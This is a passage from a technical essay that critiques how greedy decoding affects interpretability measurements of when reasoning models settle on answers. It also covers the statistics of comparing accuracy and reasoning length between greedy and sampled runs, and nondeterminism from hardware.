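Limited compute is unlikely to be the reason. The full evaluation took about 200 GPU-hours for roughly 13,500 greedy traces. At that rate, the 360 sampled traces would have taken a little over five GPU-hours.

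Of the two models, only the distilled one is a reasoning model. The models also ran on different benchmarks, so any difference between their results could come from the model or the task. The re-run did not test a reasoning model on mathematics, where traces can be very long and sampling can change their course at many points.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that two combinations are too few. Li and colleagues sampled three responses per problem at temperature 0.7 and took the majority answer. Across 40 Tracking Shuffled Objects problems, the 32B distilled model's accuracy fell from 85% to 27.5%. They attribute the drop to reasoning that is fragile under random variation, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix's claim that temperature makes no fundamental difference. The drop could also come from traces that hit a length limit or answers that the scoring program failed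 to recognize. Either way, results from the 7B model on ProsQA do not automatically carry over to the 32B model.

The paper's ICML 2026 listing repeats the headline figures of 61.9% and 58.0%, and its abstract doesn't mention sampling. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

### What temperature can and cannot change

Temperature affects the choice of token only after the model has computed its hidden states and scores from the text so far (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026).

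Temperature therefore has no direct effect on hidden states. Given the same text, a model produces the same hidden states whether that text came from greedy decoding or from sampling, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Sampling affects the hidden states only by changing which text the model writes.

The same distinction applies to BCA. Let $B(x, y)$ be the BCA of trace $y$ on problem $x$. Temperature does not appear in it, because it depends only on the text and the model. The average over sampled traces does depend on temperature and top-p, through the probability of each trace:

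$$\bar{B}_{T,p}(x) = \sum_y P_{T,p}(y \mid x)\, B(x, y)$$

A greedy study reports $B$ for one trace and leaves out the rest of the sum. Suppose the greedy trace has a BCA of 0.3. If 60% of sampled traces follow the same approach and also have a BCA of 0.3, while the other 40% follow a different approach with a BCA of 0.8, the average is 0.5. The greedy measurement is correct for its own trace but is a poor estimate of the model's average BCA on that problem.

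Temperature can affect a readout by accident if it is applied to the logit lens's own softmax, which Li and colleagues use without a temperature. Suppose the correct answer has a readout probability of 0.25 and fifteen other tokens have 0.05 each. The readout is below the 0.3 threshold, so the model does not count as committed. Dividing the readout logits by 0.6 would raise the probability to 0.49, and the model would count as committed with no change in the text or the hidden states. A fair comparison applies the temperature only when sampling the traces.

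### Which findings sampling puts at risk

Studies that use greedy decoding make claims about single traces, how often a pattern occurs, the effects of cutting or editing a trace, and correlations across problems. Each type of claim may fail under sampling for a different reason.

Claims that something happened in a particular trace are the safest. In one MATH-500 trace, the 14B distilled model had a readout of 0.97 for the correct answer at the first step. It then spent ten more steps calculating the average speeds of five runners, and the readout never moved by more than 0.03. In a GPQA-Diamond trace, Llama 3.1 8B had a readout of at least 0.89 for the correct option throughout 15 steps, while its written calculation gave a different value. Both observations remain true however people normally run the models. Sampling could produce the same traces, because the most probable token is always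 in the top-p set. But these examples show only that the pattern is possible, not how often it occurs.

Claims about frequency are the most vulnerable to a change in decoding. The mean BCA of 0.619 and the 58.0% share of confabulated steps are averages over greedy traces, and sampling changes the set of traces. It is hard to predict whether these figures would rise or fall. Distilled R1 models can fall into loops under greedy decoding, and a readout would probably barely change while a model repeats itself. If the readout and the text disagreed during a loop, each repetition would count as another confabulated step, so greedy decoding could inflate the total. Sampling could also increase the total by producing longer traces with more text after the answer. In the ProsQA check, the distilled model's traces had nearly the same average length under both methods, so loops probably weren't common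 there.

Cutting and editing experiments can use greedy decoding for both the original trace and the continuation, as Li and colleagues did. Suppose a model would answer correctly in 55% of samples if cut off at one point and in 95% if cut off later. A greedy continuation would probably be correct at both points, hiding the 40-point difference. If the rates were 45% and 55%, and only one wrong answer were possible, the greedy continuation would be wrong at the first point and correct at the second, making a 10-point difference look like a complete reversal. Averaging over hundreds of traces reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

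Li and colleagues also use greedy decoding to help explain their hidden-reasoning result. Cutting a trace just before a large jump in the readout hadn't reduced accuracy, and they suggest that the text before the cut was enough for greedy decoding to reach the same answer again. In a follow-up on 73 traces, accuracy relative to a nearby cut was 2.7 points lower when they cut before the jump, which could be chance, and 13.7 points higher when they cut after it. The gap suggests that the earlier text was often not enough. By sampling continuations, they could have measured how often the model recovered the answer from each point.

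Researchers can avoid relying on a single continuation by measuring the answer's probability directly or by sampling many continuations. Li and colleagues also measured this probability in the donor corruption test. Corrupting a confabulated step reduced it by 0.009 less than corrupting a nearby step, a difference in the same direction as their accuracy results, but the traces were still greedy. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is inadequate for causal claims because a reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible traces. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) samples its continuations at the same settings as the original trace, including a temperature of 0.7, so that the two are comparable.

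Correlations across problems can survive sampling, but greedy decoding may distort their size. Each problem contributes one trace, which may be unusual for that problem, and these accidents act as noise. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of BCA between problems and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between samples of the same problem. With $k$ samples per problem, the reliability of each problem's average is

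$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}$$

A correlation with another, perfectly measured quantity is multiplied by $\sqrt{R_k}$. If the two variances are equal, reliability is 0.5 with one trace per problem and 0.8 with four, so a true correlation of −0.60 would appear as about −0.42 and −0.54, respectively. These figures assume the greedy trace is a typical draw. If greedy decoding causes loops mainly on hard problems, it could also create a correlation with difficulty that sampled text would not show.

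The correlation between BCA and the benefit of reasoning is less vulnerable to this noise because Li and colleagues calculated it across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, each averaged over dozens or hundreds of problems. A systematic difference between greedy and sampled traces would be a bigger concern.

### Do probes fitted to greedy text work on sampled text?

Another risk is that a trained probe may learn features specific to greedy text. No published test seems to address this for answer commitment. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. They predicted whether an answer was correct from how widely each attention head spread its attention over the text. They used nearly greedy outputs and also tested whether the method generalizes to temperature 1.

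A probe fitted to greedy text could do worse on sampled text for at least two reasons. The hidden signal could be weaker in sampled text, or it could be present in a form the probe had not learned. Fitting a second probe to sampled text would help distinguish between these explanations.

*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) used signals based on the uncertainty of a model's next-token predictions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It ran Phi-3.5-Mini on 500 mathematics problems at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, with three random seeds at each temperature. The strongest signals kept a ROC-AUC between 0.78 and 0.84 throughout, while several others improved as the temperature rose. The ranking therefore held, although some individual values changed. These signals concern correctness, so the result provides little evidence about when a model settles on an answer.

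The logit lens needs no training, so a researcher can apply the same readout to greedy and sampled traces. However, Li and colleagues calibrated the thresholds for their mismatch types on 50 problems, and those thresholds may need checking on sampled text.

### How to measure early settling on sampled traces

A proper test of the greedy finding would start with one greedy trace and several traces sampled at the developer's recommended settings for each problem. Three samples are enough to detect some variation, but two recent studies of hidden states used ten. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) ran models that search for information ten times on each of 100 questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested its probes at fixed points from the start of the reasoning to the end, on ten runs of each of 302 questions.

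The token limit has to be high enough for the model to finish. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) first used a limit of 1,024 tokens. In thinking mode, the model appeared to commit to a wrong answer in 45% to 95% of runs, depending on the condition, which suggested that thinking helped. But in 31 of the 35 runs that seemed to show no commitment, the limit had cut the model off mid-thought. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rate was 85% to 100% and the apparent benefit disappeared.

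The researcher then feeds each finished trace back through the model and calculates the readout at every step, using the same step parser, layer and threshold for greedy and sampled text. If the readout is a trained probe, all traces from one problem should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe could do well by recognizing the problem. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) split their data this way in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*.

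Their results also show why a comparison of greedy and sampled traces should use the same probe for both. They trained two probes on the same hidden states of Qwen3-8B, but with different labels and several different training choices. They compared incorrect traces that one step had made unrecoverable with incorrect traces that could still have been rescued. One probe scored the unrecoverable trace higher 76% of the time, and the other only 40% of the time. If a researcher trained one probe on greedy traces and another on sampled ones, a difference in the results could come from the probes' training instead of the decoding.

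#### Tracking the model's own answer

Each trace needs two readouts, one for the correct answer and one for the answer the sample gave. In the published check, Llama's accuracy was 0.600, so 72 of its 180 sampled traces ended in a wrong answer. For those traces, a readout for the correct answer can't show when the model settled on the answer it gave. The text search has to follow the same answer as the readout, or BCA would compare results for two different answers.

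*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) did something similar. For each problem, it sampled a trace and its answer, cut the trace at ten points, and measured how probable that answer was at each point. If a model had settled on its answer at the start, the probability should have been about as high after a partial trace as after the full one. In nearly all the models, it rose towards the end, and the study concludes that they were using their reasoning. This is evidence against very early settling as a general rule. But the average probability can climb gradually even if the probability in each trace jumps at a single point, so the average does not show when any one trace settled.

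Comparing early readouts with the final answer can make the answer look settled too soon. If 90% of samples end in answer A, a readout that always favors A at the first step will match the final answer 90% of the time, even if nothing in the trace has fixed that answer yet. Researchers can check for this by comparing samples of the same problem that end in different answers. If traces ending in A and traces ending in B already have different readouts at step 3, they had begun to separate by then. If the readout favors A in both groups, it reflects what the model tends to answer on that problem, and the B traces had not yet settled on B.

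Greedy decoding can't provide this comparison because it gives only one answer per problem. The published check would provide little data for it on the reasoning model, since a unanimity rate of 0.93 means the three samples disagreed on only about four ProsQA problems, compared with 15 MATH-500 problems for Llama. The experiment therefore needs harder problems as well as more samples.

Some evidence suggests that hidden states can distinguish between samples of the same problem once the samples have reached an answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a probe chose the answer most likely to be correct from 30 generated for the same question. This raised accuracy on every task tested, by 30 to 40 points for some types of error. But the probe was trained on the last token of the answer, so its success does not show that the information was available earlier.

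#### Separating problems from samples

The next step is to average BCA within each problem before averaging across problems. Ten samples of one problem are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the standard deviation of BCA is 0.2 between problems and 0.2 between samples of the same problem. With three samples of each of 60 problems, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 + 0.04/3}{60}} \approx 0.030$$

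Treating the 180 traces as independent would give 0.021, which would make the result look more precise than it is. Going from three to ten samples per problem would reduce the correct figure only to 0.027. Adding problems improves the precision of the overall mean more than adding samples, which is useful for measuring how much the model varies on a single problem. Subhnil and colleagues account for the dependence between traces from the same problem by resampling whole problems when they calculate confidence intervals.

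If $\sigma_w$ is small, the greedy trace is probably a fair guide to the sampled traces on that problem, and the main question is whether it is consistently higher or lower than they are. If $\sigma_w$ is large, a statement such as "the model settles early on this problem" has little meaning without a probability attached. The greedy trace can also be ranked against the ten sampled traces for the same problem. If it were another random draw, it would have the lowest BCA of the eleven in about 9% of problems. A much larger share would mean that greedy decoding exaggerates the disagreement between readout and text.

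Similar hidden states across samples would not be enough to show that a model had settled on an answer. Mehta and Datta compared hidden states at the same step across repeated runs. In Llama 3.1 70B, greater similarity at the fourth step went with less variation in run length (a correlation of −0.35), but it didn't predict whether the runs gave the same answer (−0.13, which could be chance). Much of the first correlation came from runs that had retrieved the same text. Samples that happen to use similar wording could create the same effect in an ordinary reasoning trace.

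A readout can also detect information before the model is ready to use it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about multi-digit arithmetic, where the model's own preferred answer usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning. The paper recommends comparing a probe's early reading with that preferred answer and checking whether the preference lasts. On sampled traces, this means recording both at every step and dating the model's commitment from the last change in its preferred answer.

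## Comparing accuracy between greedy and sampled runs

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 66.7% with greedy decoding to 60.0% with sampling, which Li and colleagues treat as a small drop. But the two percentages estimate different things, and with only 60 problems, both could be far off by chance.

### What the two scores estimate

Greedy accuracy is the share of problems on which one particular trace, the greedy one, ends in the right answer. Sampled accuracy estimates the model's average chance of success. Let $g_i$ be 1 if the greedy trace for problem $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $p_i$ be the probability that a sampled trace is correct. Over $n$ problems,

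$$A_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad A_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Nobody observes $p_i$ directly. Researchers estimate it from the share of $k$ samples that are correct.

Greedy and sampled accuracy can differ for the same model on the same problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true/false questions that the model answers in a single token. If $p_i$, the probability of sampling the correct answer to question $i$, is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions, sampled accuracy is 2/3. Greedy decoding picks the likelier token, so it is right whenever $p_i$ is above 1/2, which gives an accuracy of 3/4.

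With long traces, greedy decoding does not always reach the more likely answer, and sampled runs can be more accurate than greedy ones. Suppose one early token decides between two approaches to a problem, and the model takes a failing approach in 55% of samples and a working one in 45%. Greedy decoding takes the failing approach every time and scores 0%, while sampled accuracy is 45%. Across a benchmark, gains on some problems can cancel losses on others, so equal totals do not mean the model solved the same problems.

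### Two sources of uncertainty

A sampled accuracy depends on which problems are in the test and on which traces the model happened to write. As with average Belief-CoT Agreement (BCA), the two sources add up, with $\sigma_b^2$ now the variance of $p_i$ between problems and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance within a problem:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{A}_{\text{sampled}}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

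*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. More samples per problem reduce only the prediction noise. Miller calculates that $\sigma_b^2$ is 1/12 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 1/6 if $p_i$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, going from one sample to two cuts the total variance by a third and going to four cuts it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

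Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise. In the same example, greedy decoding rounds every $p_i$ to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between problems from 1/12 to 1/4. Sampling one answer per problem gives the same total variance, 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so greedy decoding gains no precision and moves all the noise into the part that repeated runs cannot reduce. Wang found a similar trade-off when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

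Since greedy and sampled runs use the same problems, it is better to take the difference on each problem and then average. If $d_i$ is the share of correct samples minus $g_i$, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. A problem that is hard under one method is usually hard under the other, and subtracting removes this shared difficulty. Wang gives the example of two models that each score about 50% on the 164 problems of HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Without pairing, a gap must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 with many samples per problem.

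A comparison of greedy and sampled runs gets only part of that last improvement, because averaging reduces the noise in the sampled score on each problem, but greedy decoding still contributes a single 0 or 1. In Miller's evenly spread example, the standard deviation of $d_i$ is 0.37 with three samples per problem and falls only to 0.29 with an unlimited number.

### The Llama figures worked through

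Llama's greedy score was 40 out of 60, which has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.667 \times 0.333 / 60} \approx 0.061$. The sampled score was 0.600 ± 0.014, but the ± figure is undefined and may cover fewer sources of variation, so its smaller size doesn't necessarily mean the sampled score is more precise.

The ± figure is very probably the standard deviation of accuracy across three runs on the same 60 problems. A score of 0.600 means 108 of the 180 samples were correct. If the three runs had 35, 36 and 37 correct answers, the standard deviation of their accuracies would be 0.0136, which rounds to 0.014. The same calculation works for the distilled model on ProsQA, where runs with 57, 59 and 59 correct answers give the published 0.972 ± 0.016.

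The spread between runs leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true/false questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. The spread between runs is zero, yet a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each score has a standard deviation of about 5 questions. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measured both kinds of variation in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.0044 across three random seeds. Resampling the templates behind the questions gave a 95% interval of ±0.09 to ±0.10, which corresponds to a standard error more than ten times the standard deviation across seeds.

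We can estimate the corresponding figure for Llama from the unanimity rate. All three samples gave the same answer on 45 of the 60 problems, so only the other 15 could have a mix of correct and incorrect samples. The estimated standard error of the sampled score is therefore between about 0.055 and 0.063, roughly four times the published ±.

If the greedy and sampled scores were independent, the 95% interval for the 6.7-point gap would be at least ±16 points. Pairing the scores by problem would narrow it, but the appendix does not include per-problem results. If the per-problem differences had a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be $0.4/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.052$ and the interval about ±10 points. Sampling could then have lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 17 points or raised it by as much as 3.

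The assumed standard deviation of 0.4 is plausible but uncertain. Wang's rule of thumb for two different models with one answer each would give 0.49 and an interval of ±12 points. If Llama's greedy traces behaved like a fourth sample, the unanimity rate would imply a standard deviation of at most 0.33 and an interval of at most ±8 points. The gap would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation were below about 0.26.

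### Testing whether two accuracies are the same

Under the assumption of 0.4, the Llama result is not statistically significant. The two accuracies could still differ, since the interval also includes a fall of 15 points, and the test may have been too small to detect a difference. By Miller's sample-size formula, a comparison on 60 problems has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 14 points.

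Equivalence testing assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data rule it out. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, greedy and sampled accuracy count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin. For Llama, that interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 2, so the result would pass only with a margin of more than 15 points. Li and colleagues state that accuracy stayed within 7 points of greedy decoding, but this is the observed gap and does not account for the uncertainty.

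For a margin $\delta$ of 5 points and 80% power, assuming no true difference, the number of problems needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \, \sigma_d^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{8.57 \times 0.16}{0.0025} \approx 550$$

Here $\sigma_d$ is the assumed standard deviation of 0.4. Even all of MATH-500's 500 problems would be slightly too few. If the true difference were 2 points instead of zero, the test would need about 1,100 problems. More samples per problem help somewhat. In Miller's evenly spread example, going from three samples to a very large number reduces the requirement from about 480 problems to 290.

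*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines paired comparisons with equivalence margins fixed in advance. It also includes a null test that compares two sets of samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. A decoding study could include a similar test by splitting its sampled runs into two groups and measuring how far their accuracies differ.

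The ProsQA comparison is weak for a different reason, because the task was easy for the distilled model. The model got 57 of 60 problems right under greedy decoding, so sampling could have raised its accuracy by at most 5 points. On a task this easy, the model could score similarly under sampling even if its reasoning changed considerably.

### Studies of temperature and accuracy

Early results for standard language models were mixed. Renze and Guven (2024) tested nine models with five prompting methods on multiple-choice problems and found no significant difference in accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1. Song and colleagues (*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, NAACL 2025) found that greedy decoding generally did better than sampling on most of their tasks. Neither result necessarily holds for models that write thousands of tokens before answering.

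Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that decoding settings strongly affect the accuracy of small reasoning models. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. When they changed only the random seed, accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds, mostly on the two competition sets, which have only 30 and 40 problems. They recommend using at least ten seeds for benchmarks of that size.

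They also varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9, averaging over ten seeds on the small benchmarks and three on MATH-500. Accuracy changed by up to 15 points, and the best scores came at higher temperatures. Varying top-p at a temperature of 0.8 changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Seed noise can't easily explain a 15-point change, because averaging over ten seeds reduces a typical standard deviation of 5 points to about 1.6. Greedy decoding can therefore noticeably understate these models' accuracy in normal use.

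Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that temperature had almost no effect on average accuracy. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, generating 1,024 traces per problem at every temperature above 0. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was nearly identical across temperatures on all five benchmarks. The main runs seem to have had thinking mode off, since the paper mentions turning it on only for a separate comparison. That may explain part of the disagreement with Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose models all wrote long chains of thought.

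Wu and colleagues found that models solved different hard problems at different temperatures, even though average accuracy was equal. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B found at least one correct answer to 60.0% of the problems at temperature 0.6, and to 73.3% across all temperatures combined. It solved one problem, which involved counting the zeros of a trigonometric function, in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9.

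That example is weak evidence on its own. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would still be a 14% chance of no successes in 1,024 attempts. Combining temperatures also means drawing about twelve times as many samples. To control for this, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 samples at one temperature. This solved no further problems once they excluded lucky guesses, while spreading samples over several temperatures added about two problems out of 30. The effect may therefore be real, but it concerns answers the model almost never reaches. On most problems, the success rates at two temperatures were close, which suggests that the averages were not equal mainly because gains on some problems cancelled losses on others.

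Salah and Muneer (2026) claim in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* that the best temperature depends on the prompt. They tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems at four temperatures, with and without an instruction to work step by step, and generated one response per problem in each condition. The results with reasoning enabled were as follows.

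| Temperature | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21/39 | 21/39 | 42/78 |
| 0.4 | 23/39 | 21/39 | 44/78 |
| 0.7 | 23/39 | 20/39 | 43/78 |
| 1.0 | 20/39 | 23/39 | 43/78 |

The plain prompt did best at moderate temperatures and the step-by-step prompt at 1.0, but the differences are two or three problems. A score of 21 out of 39 has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so these results do not establish that any temperature is better. Salah and Muneer also report that the advantage of enabling reasoning grew from 6 times at temperature 0 to 14.3 times at 1.0. Almost all of that growth came from the runs without reasoning, where correct answers fell from 7 to 3 out of 78, while the total with reasoning barely changed.

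Grading affected measured accuracy more than temperature did. When Salah and Muneer checked all 624 responses by hand, accuracy rose from 22–24% to 29–32%, because the automatic parser had rejected many correct answers. A comparison of greedy and sampled runs could be misleading if one method produces more answers in a format the parser misses.

### Greedy runs that do not repeat

Greedy accuracy can change when the same model runs on a different machine. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. In BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 can add up to two different sums depending on the order. Graphics processors (GPUs) split large sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts depends on the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of problems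 processed at once).

These differences are usually too small to matter, but greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model therefore wrote a different word and generated the rest of its response from a different context. Such near-ties were common in the reasoning models tested.

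Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They compared BF16 with two more precise number formats, FP16 (also 16-bit) and FP32 (32-bit). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, for the two models that Li and colleagues used in their sampling check.

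| Model | Benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Llama's 0.94 points on MATH-500 was measured over all 500 problems. If rounding affects each problem independently, the figure for a set of 60 would be about 2.7 points. Changing hardware could therefore move Llama's greedy score by a substantial fraction of the 6.7-point gap that Li and colleagues observed between greedy decoding and sampling.

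The traces varied much more than the scores. In BF16, the distilled model's traces on MATH-500 diverged on more than 90% of problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that 49% to 100% of greedy generations diverged across number formats, depending on the setting. The divergences began at tokens where the top two candidates were close.

This weakens the main argument for greedy decoding in interpretability studies, which is reproducibility. A second lab with different GPUs may get a different trace for most problems, and therefore a different readout at each step. Hardware variation can't replace sampling, because rounding can change a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied. Sampling at temperature 0.6 can also choose a different token when one is clearly ahead, so it reaches many continuations that changing hardware never would.

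Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars, or doing a single greedy run in FP32. FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so they also offer LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Averaging does not completely remove hardware effects. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several seeds and still found differences of up to 6 points across five computing clusters for the 7B distilled model on AIME 2024.

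### What equal accuracy implies about the reasoning

If sampling often made the model incoherent or sent it into failing approaches, accuracy should fall unless sampling improved it as much elsewhere. A well-powered equivalence test showing similar accuracy in greedy and sampled runs would therefore rule out frequent failures of this kind without offsetting gains. Equal accuracy also makes average BCA easier to compare. Because Li and colleagues' readout follows the correct answer, BCA can differ between correct and incorrect traces. Suppose it is 0.5 in correct traces and 0.8 in incorrect ones. A fall in accuracy from 66.7% to 60.0% would raise the average from 0.60 to 0.62 with no change within either group.

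Equal accuracy in greedy and sampled runs doesn't show when the model settled on its answers, even if it gets exactly the same problems right in both. A change in accuracy wouldn't refute early commitment either, because a model can settle on a wrong answer as early as on a right one.

Other measures of behaviour need their own checks under sampling. *Nudgeability* (2026) repeated a greedy study of how reasoning models respond to confidence signals, using three seeds at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. The strength of the models' response was fairly stable across seeds, which supports the greedy finding. The share of responses that suited the model's actual competence varied more, moving from one side of 50% to the other in several experiments, which casts doubt on the greedy finding for that measure.

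## Comparing the length of reasoning

In the re-run at temperature 0.6, Llama 3.1 8B's traces on MATH-500 were on average 19.7% longer than its greedy traces, while the distilled R1 model's traces on ProsQA were 2.7% shorter. Li and colleagues take the 19.7% increase as a sign that extra reasoning text adds little. Average length is poor evidence for this, because a few very long traces can skew it.

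### Why mean length misleads

If a model answers the same prompt many times, a few responses usually run far longer than the rest. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. A log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail, fitted the lengths for only 60.3% of the prompts, while a log-t distribution, which has a heavier tail, fitted 93.1%. A log-t distribution has no finite mean, because extremely long responses are too common for the average to settle. In practice a token limit cuts these responses off, so the average depends partly on the limit the researcher chose.

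The length of reasoning text also has a long tail. *From Long to Short* (2025) took 16 samples per question, using prompts that capped the number of steps, and found a long tail for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, the same model and benchmark as in the re-run. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) ran selected prompts 100 times each and found that the tail is heavier for some prompts than for others. On a small benchmark, a single prompt with a heavy tail can dominate the average length.

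Wrong answers also tend to have longer traces, as *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found on three datasets. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), failed traces often alternated between wrong answers and repeated the same checks. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most of the extra text comes after an early mistake, which the model then builds on in plausible-looking steps. A fall in accuracy can therefore raise the mean length even if the lengths of correct and incorrect traces don't change.

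The size of this effect depends on the model and the task. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted MATH-500 traces into ten groups by length. Accuracy fell sharply in the longest traces from R1 and a distilled R1 model, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% right in its longest group, a few points below its best. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning about other people's beliefs and found that errors clustered at extreme lengths on the hardest benchmark, but much less on the easier ones.

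### A comparison that one loop can't reverse

Suppose a model produces one greedy trace and one sampled trace for each of five problems, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per trace. On the fifth problem, the greedy trace repeats the same sentence until it hits the limit.

| Problem | Greedy length | Sampled length | Sampled ÷ greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 1.2 |
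| 3 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 0.2 |
| Mean length | 8,000 | 3,600 | 0.45 |
| Median length | 3,000 | 3,600 | 1.2 |

The sampled trace is 20% longer on four of the five problems, but the sampled mean is 55% lower. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the looping trace would have been cut off there, and both means would have been 3,600 tokens. This change of limit would not have affected either median.

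As with accuracy, a paired comparison is better still. Let $G_i$ be the length of the greedy trace for problem $i$ and $L_{i1}, \dots, L_{ik}$ the lengths of the $k$ sampled traces. The log ratio for the problem is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln L_{ij} - \ln G_i$$

On this scale, a 20% increase counts the same on a short problem as on a long one, and doubling cancels halving. In the example, four problems have a log ratio of 0.18 and the fifth has −1.61. The median is 0.18, meaning sampled traces are 20% longer, while the mean is −0.18, meaning they are 16% shorter. Taking logs weakens the loop's influence on the mean but doesn't remove it, so the median log ratio is the safer summary.

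The order of the steps matters because the mean of skewed lengths is higher than their median. If lengths are log-normal with a standard deviation of $s$ on the log scale, the mean is $e^{s^2/2}$ times the median. Arthur measured a typical $s$ of 0.42 for gpt-oss-20b at temperature 1, which puts the mean 9% above the median. Averaging the raw lengths first would therefore make sampling seem to lengthen the reasoning by 9% on a problem where the greedy trace had the median length.

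A median can be completely unaffected by loops, so researchers should also report the share of traces that hit the limit. The natural length of those traces is unknown, so the 30,000 in the table is only a lower bound. Researchers can also compare lengths separately on problems that both methods solved and problems that both missed, to avoid mistaking a change in accuracy for a change in length.

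### Why greedy decoding causes loops

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times.

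| Model | Responses that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

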